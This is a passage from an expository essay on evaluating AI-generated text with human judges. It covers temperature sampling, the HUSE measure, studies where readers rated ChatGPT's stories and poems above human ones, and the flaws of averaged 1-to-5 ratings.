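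The comparison is weak when there are few human texts. Cheng and colleagues had only thirty, and their specialists wrongly suspected 43% to 83% of them, depending on how one counts answers that called a text a mixture of human and AI writing.

### Doubt from playing safe

A generator can also avoid suspicion by sticking to common phrasing. Many programs control this with a setting called temperature, t. The program picks each word with a probability proportional to p^(1/t), where p is the model's probability for that word. At t = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. At t = 0.7, a word that was ten times as likely as another becomes about 27 times as likely, because 10^(1/0.7) ≈ 27. The text then contains fewer odd words for readers to object to, but also fewer of the unusual things that people write.

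Readers can't notice from a single text what the generator never writes. Suppose people use a hundred different sentences in some situation, and a program always produces the same one. A reader who sees one text at a time and knows nothing about the program will be no better at spotting it than at spotting a perfect imitator. Software can find this repetition by counting, which is why the decoding strategy that best fooled the readers in Ippolito's study was the easiest for software to detect.

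Hashimoto and colleagues designed a measure to catch this kind of dullness, which they called HUSE, for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation. It estimates how often the best possible judge would be wrong. If half the texts come from each source, and L* is twice that judge's error rate, then

L* = 1 − TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. L* is 0 if the judge is never wrong and 1 if the judge can only guess. For the three thank-you notes in the earlier example, it was 0.7.

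The best judge needs only two numbers for each text, the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the model would. The judge answers "human" if the first is larger. The second can be computed from the model. The first is unknown, so Hashimoto and colleagues estimated it by having twenty crowd workers rate how typical each sentence was, from 1 to 5, and averaging the ratings. They tested this method on Reddit comments and found a correlation of 0.92 between a comment's average rating and the logarithm of how often it appeared on the site.

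So each sentence y gets two numbers,

(log p_model(y) / length of y, average typicality rating),

and HUSE is twice the error rate of a simple classifier that uses only these two. The classifier treats 100 human and 100 machine sentences as points on a plane, and guesses the source of each from the 16 points nearest to it. Running it on the ratings alone gives a second score, HUSE-Q, which measures quality as readers perceive it. The diversity score is then

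HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

Suppose people stuck at a harbour send one of four messages, and a generator nearly always produces the first.

| Message | Sent by people | Sent by the generator | Typicality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ferry's late again." | 25% | 97% | 4.5 |
| "Boat delayed, start without me." | 25% | 1% | 4.5 |
| "Stuck at the harbour." | 25% | 1% | 4.5 |
| "Still no sign of the ferry." | 25% | 1% | 4.5 |

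Every message has the same rating, so a judge who sees only the ratings is wrong half the time, and HUSE-Q is 1. On a form with a "can't tell" option, the generator's messages would get that answer as often as people's. A judge who also knows the generator's probabilities will answer "machine" for the first message and "human" for the others. This gets a quarter of the human messages and 3% of the generator's wrong, an average error rate of 14%. HUSE and HUSE-D are therefore both 0.28.

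The results for real generators show the same pattern. Each score is twice the classifier's error rate, so the classifier's accuracy is one minus half the score.

| Task | Temperature | Accuracy from ratings alone | Accuracy from ratings and model probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1.0 | 71% | 73.5% |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 54% | 87% |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 1.0 | 72% | 72% |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 0.7 | 54% | 75.5% |

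Lowering the temperature made the program's headlines easier to separate from the journalists', even though it almost closed the gap in ratings. This was because journalists often used wording that the program would hardly ever produce. One wrote "NFL's Bills shake up front office" about a football team that had sacked its president, and the program gave "front office" a low probability. With 200 sentences per test, the accuracy of separating human from machine text has a margin of error of five to seven points, so the jump for headlines is reliable, but the small rise for Reddit replies, from 72% to 75.5%, could be chance.

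At a temperature of 1, combining the model's probabilities with the ratings made little or no difference. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that human judgement is a fair test of a generator that draws words directly from its own probabilities. The objection about playing safe therefore applies mainly when developers restrict the choice of words, as many do.

HUSE needs the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide in full. It can show that a generator's text is far from human writing but can't prove that it is close, since a judge with better information than the two numbers might still find differences. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested only single sentences, from models that are long out of date.

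Recent models still seem to lack variety, though on a larger scale than word choice. 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because its stupid and bad* reports on research at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind with more than 50,000 AI-written short stories. The stories resembled one another, with tidy single plots and overexplained themes, and each company's models had recurring features, such as GPT's frequent dream sequences. One dream sequence gives a reader no reason to suspect a machine, and neither does one Emily in a news article.

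### Stories that readers liked and couldn't place

A perfect imitation is only as good as the writing it imitates. If a generator perfectly matched hurried product reviews, readers couldn't tell the two apart, but that wouldn't mean either was well written. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the comparison texts could come from experts instead of people in general.

Readers can also prefer the machine's text to the human one. *Bot or not*, a 2026 paper by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University in the journal Judgment and Decision Making, studied this with short stories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader that the author was a person or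 an AI, sometimes falsely, which let them separate the effect of the label from that of the text.

Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written the story raised ratings by about 3%. The text mattered more than readers' beliefs about who wrote it, but the effect of those beliefs was large enough to distort a comparison between two similar generators.

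These percentages depend on just six stories. The human average would trail by the same amount if two of the human stories had scored the same as ChatGPT's and the third had scored about 17% lower. Reducing this dependence would take more stories rather than more readers.

In two further experiments, 905 adults read a pair of stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and said which was which. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. If each had about 450 readers, the margin of error is about five points, so guessing could explain the 52% but not the 39%. In the model for pairs, 39% corresponds to a d′ of about −0.4. Clark's crowd workers had a d′ of 0.42 with GPT-2, so readers in the 39% experiment noticed about as much difference between the stories as those workers did, but usually drew the wrong conclusion from it.

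A likely reason is that they credited the better story to the person, as the Czech readers did with the more readable passage. If so, their answers about authorship partly measured how much they liked the stories. That link holds only while readers think machines write badly. Readers who expect smooth, pleasant prose from machines may credit the better story to the machine, so the same text would pass as human less often. In these experiments, people who said they knew AI well were somewhat better at identifying the author, while those who said they knew literature well were not.

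Readers also rated AI stories higher in smaller blind tests. In Farrell (2026), *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, twenty people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, and gave the AI stories slightly higher ratings. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a quiz by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence in which 964 people voted on eight stories of about 350 words. As a group, the voters were right about three stories, wrong about three and evenly divided on the other two, and they rated the AI stories higher on average. Each test used too few stories to prove much, but it is somewhat unlikely that the human stories were weak in all of them.

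The label affected ratings in other experiments too. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes research in which people rated stories poorly after being told that an AI had written them, whether or not it had. ChatGPT's stories in that research were nearly as good as the human ones. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people judged AI-assisted creative writing to be less authentic and less enjoyable even when the words were identical.

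### Poems that seemed more human than human ones

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found a similar pattern with poetry in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Each of 1,634 non-expert readers saw ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five by ChatGPT. They identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, and they judged ChatGPT's poems to be human-written more often than the poets' own.

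Despite the paper's title, this last result means that the poems were distinguishable. If ChatGPT had matched the poets, readers would have called both kinds of poem human equally often, but they called ChatGPT's poems human more often. The gap is small, with a d′ of about −0.17 for a reader with no bias toward either answer, and the significance test treats all 16,340 answers as independent although each person gave ten of them. Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

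In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. According to Nature Asia, people who were told the poems were by an AI gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 than people who were told they were by a person, whoever the real author was. People who were told nothing about the author preferred the AI's poems.

Davis (2024) states an opinion of the poems in the title, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. That opinion doesn't contradict the readers' ratings, because a poem can please people who rarely read poetry and still seem banal to someone who reads a lot of it. The two critics in Ramos's review, who identified every poem correctly, presumably read more like Davis. A can't-tell share from general readers is therefore evidence about how such a poem would do with general readers, but it doesn't settle whether the poem is good by a critic's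 standard.

### Recognised but accepted, or unnoticed and wrong

Readers may also recognise a machine's text and think no less of it. In *A moral Turing test*, participants identified the source of moral arguments more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. Overall, they agreed no more with the human arguments than with the machine's. A developer who scored the machine's arguments by how often readers failed to identify the source would mark them down for being recognisable, which made no overall difference to how much participants agreed with them.

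Text that sounds human but is wrong is more worrying. A message about the last ferry can sound exactly as if a neighbour wrote it and still give a departure time that is an hour off. Readers who answer "can't tell" or "human" are not judging whether the time is correct. For this reason, Loth and colleagues used separate sliders for the source of a news fragment and its truth. A false news story is a failure however human it sounds, because truth matters more in news.

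### Asking about quality directly

The obvious alternative is to ask people whether a text is good, but this has problems too. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that 39% of papers in one sample used between one and five raters. Crowd workers are plentiful, but they find it very hard to judge some qualities, such as whether a text is useful or repeats itself. They may also not be reading the texts. *COMPASS* (2022), a paper about software that helps novelists, mentions an earlier experiment in which crowd workers judged passages that a program had written to fill gaps in stories. One question in eleven was a check with a known answer, and the workers did little better than random guessing on these checks.

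Ratings can mislead even when everyone is careful. Evaluators usually collect scores from 1 to 5, average them and call the generator with the highest average the best. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that this can reverse a reader's true preference. Suppose a reader's enjoyment of a text runs from 0 to 5 and the reader rounds it up to a whole number to give a rating. Every text by generator X is worth 2.9 and gets a 3. Half of generator Y's texts are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. The reader enjoys X more on average, 2.9 against 2.6, but Y gets the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3. Such a reversal can happen only if the true averages are less than one point apart, which is common when developers compare a new generator with the previous best.

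Raters also use scales differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100, so the average depends on who rated which texts. Showing everyone the same examples of a perfect and a worthless answer would help, but a story has no single perfect answer.

The short-story experiment avoids some of these problems because it assigned so many readers to stories at random, which should spread generous and strict raters fairly evenly. The rounding problem remains, since a 6% difference on a five-point scale is at most 0.3 of a step. Only an unlucky pattern of scores would reverse the result, but nobody can rule that out from the averages.

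Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking readers to compare generators instead of judging individual texts. Each reader sees some stories from two generators, then states a probability of preferring one generator to the other. To test this method, the researchers used stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, and listed five results that a good method should produce. Three were that readers prefer each model to the next smaller one. The other two came from research suggesting that readers can tell human text from the smallest model's but not from the largest's. The proposed method produced all five results, and averaged ratings produced two. The averaged ratings also put human stories below the largest model's, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider probably wrong.

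But expecting a tie between the human stories and the largest model's assumes that readers like two texts equally if they can't tell them apart. The short stories and the poems show that this is false. Readers in 2022 may have preferred GPT-3's stories, in which case the averaged ratings were right on this point, the new method was wrong, and the score would be four against three instead of five against two. This possibility weakens the experiment, but the proof that averaging can reverse a preference doesn't depend on the experiment.

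### What a can't-tell share can support

A large "can't tell" share can support the claim that particular readers, given a particular amount of text, found too little evidence to decide. Even that claim requires that those readers could spot a bad generator and that they gave similar answers for human texts of the same kind. Stronger claims, such as that the text is good, need other measurements.

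| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Readers won't notice that a machine wrote this | All three answer shares for human and machine texts, from the kind of reader who will see them, preferably without a warning |
| The generator writes the way people do | The accuracy of detection software on many of its texts, or HUSE where the model's probabilities are available |
| Readers like the text | Preferences or ratings from people who don't know who wrote it, over many different texts |
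| What the text says is true | A check of the facts |

Researchers who want to measure both quality and detectability with the same people should ask about quality first, because suspecting that a machine wrote a text lowers its ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people compared pairs of moral passages on ten qualities, with "no preference" as a possible answer, before anyone mentioned computers. The researchers then asked who they thought had written the passages. Most said undergraduates, and only seven people, or 2.5%, guessed that some were not by humans. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written some of the passages and asked which ones. Almost all of the quality ratings therefore came from people who had not suspected a machine.
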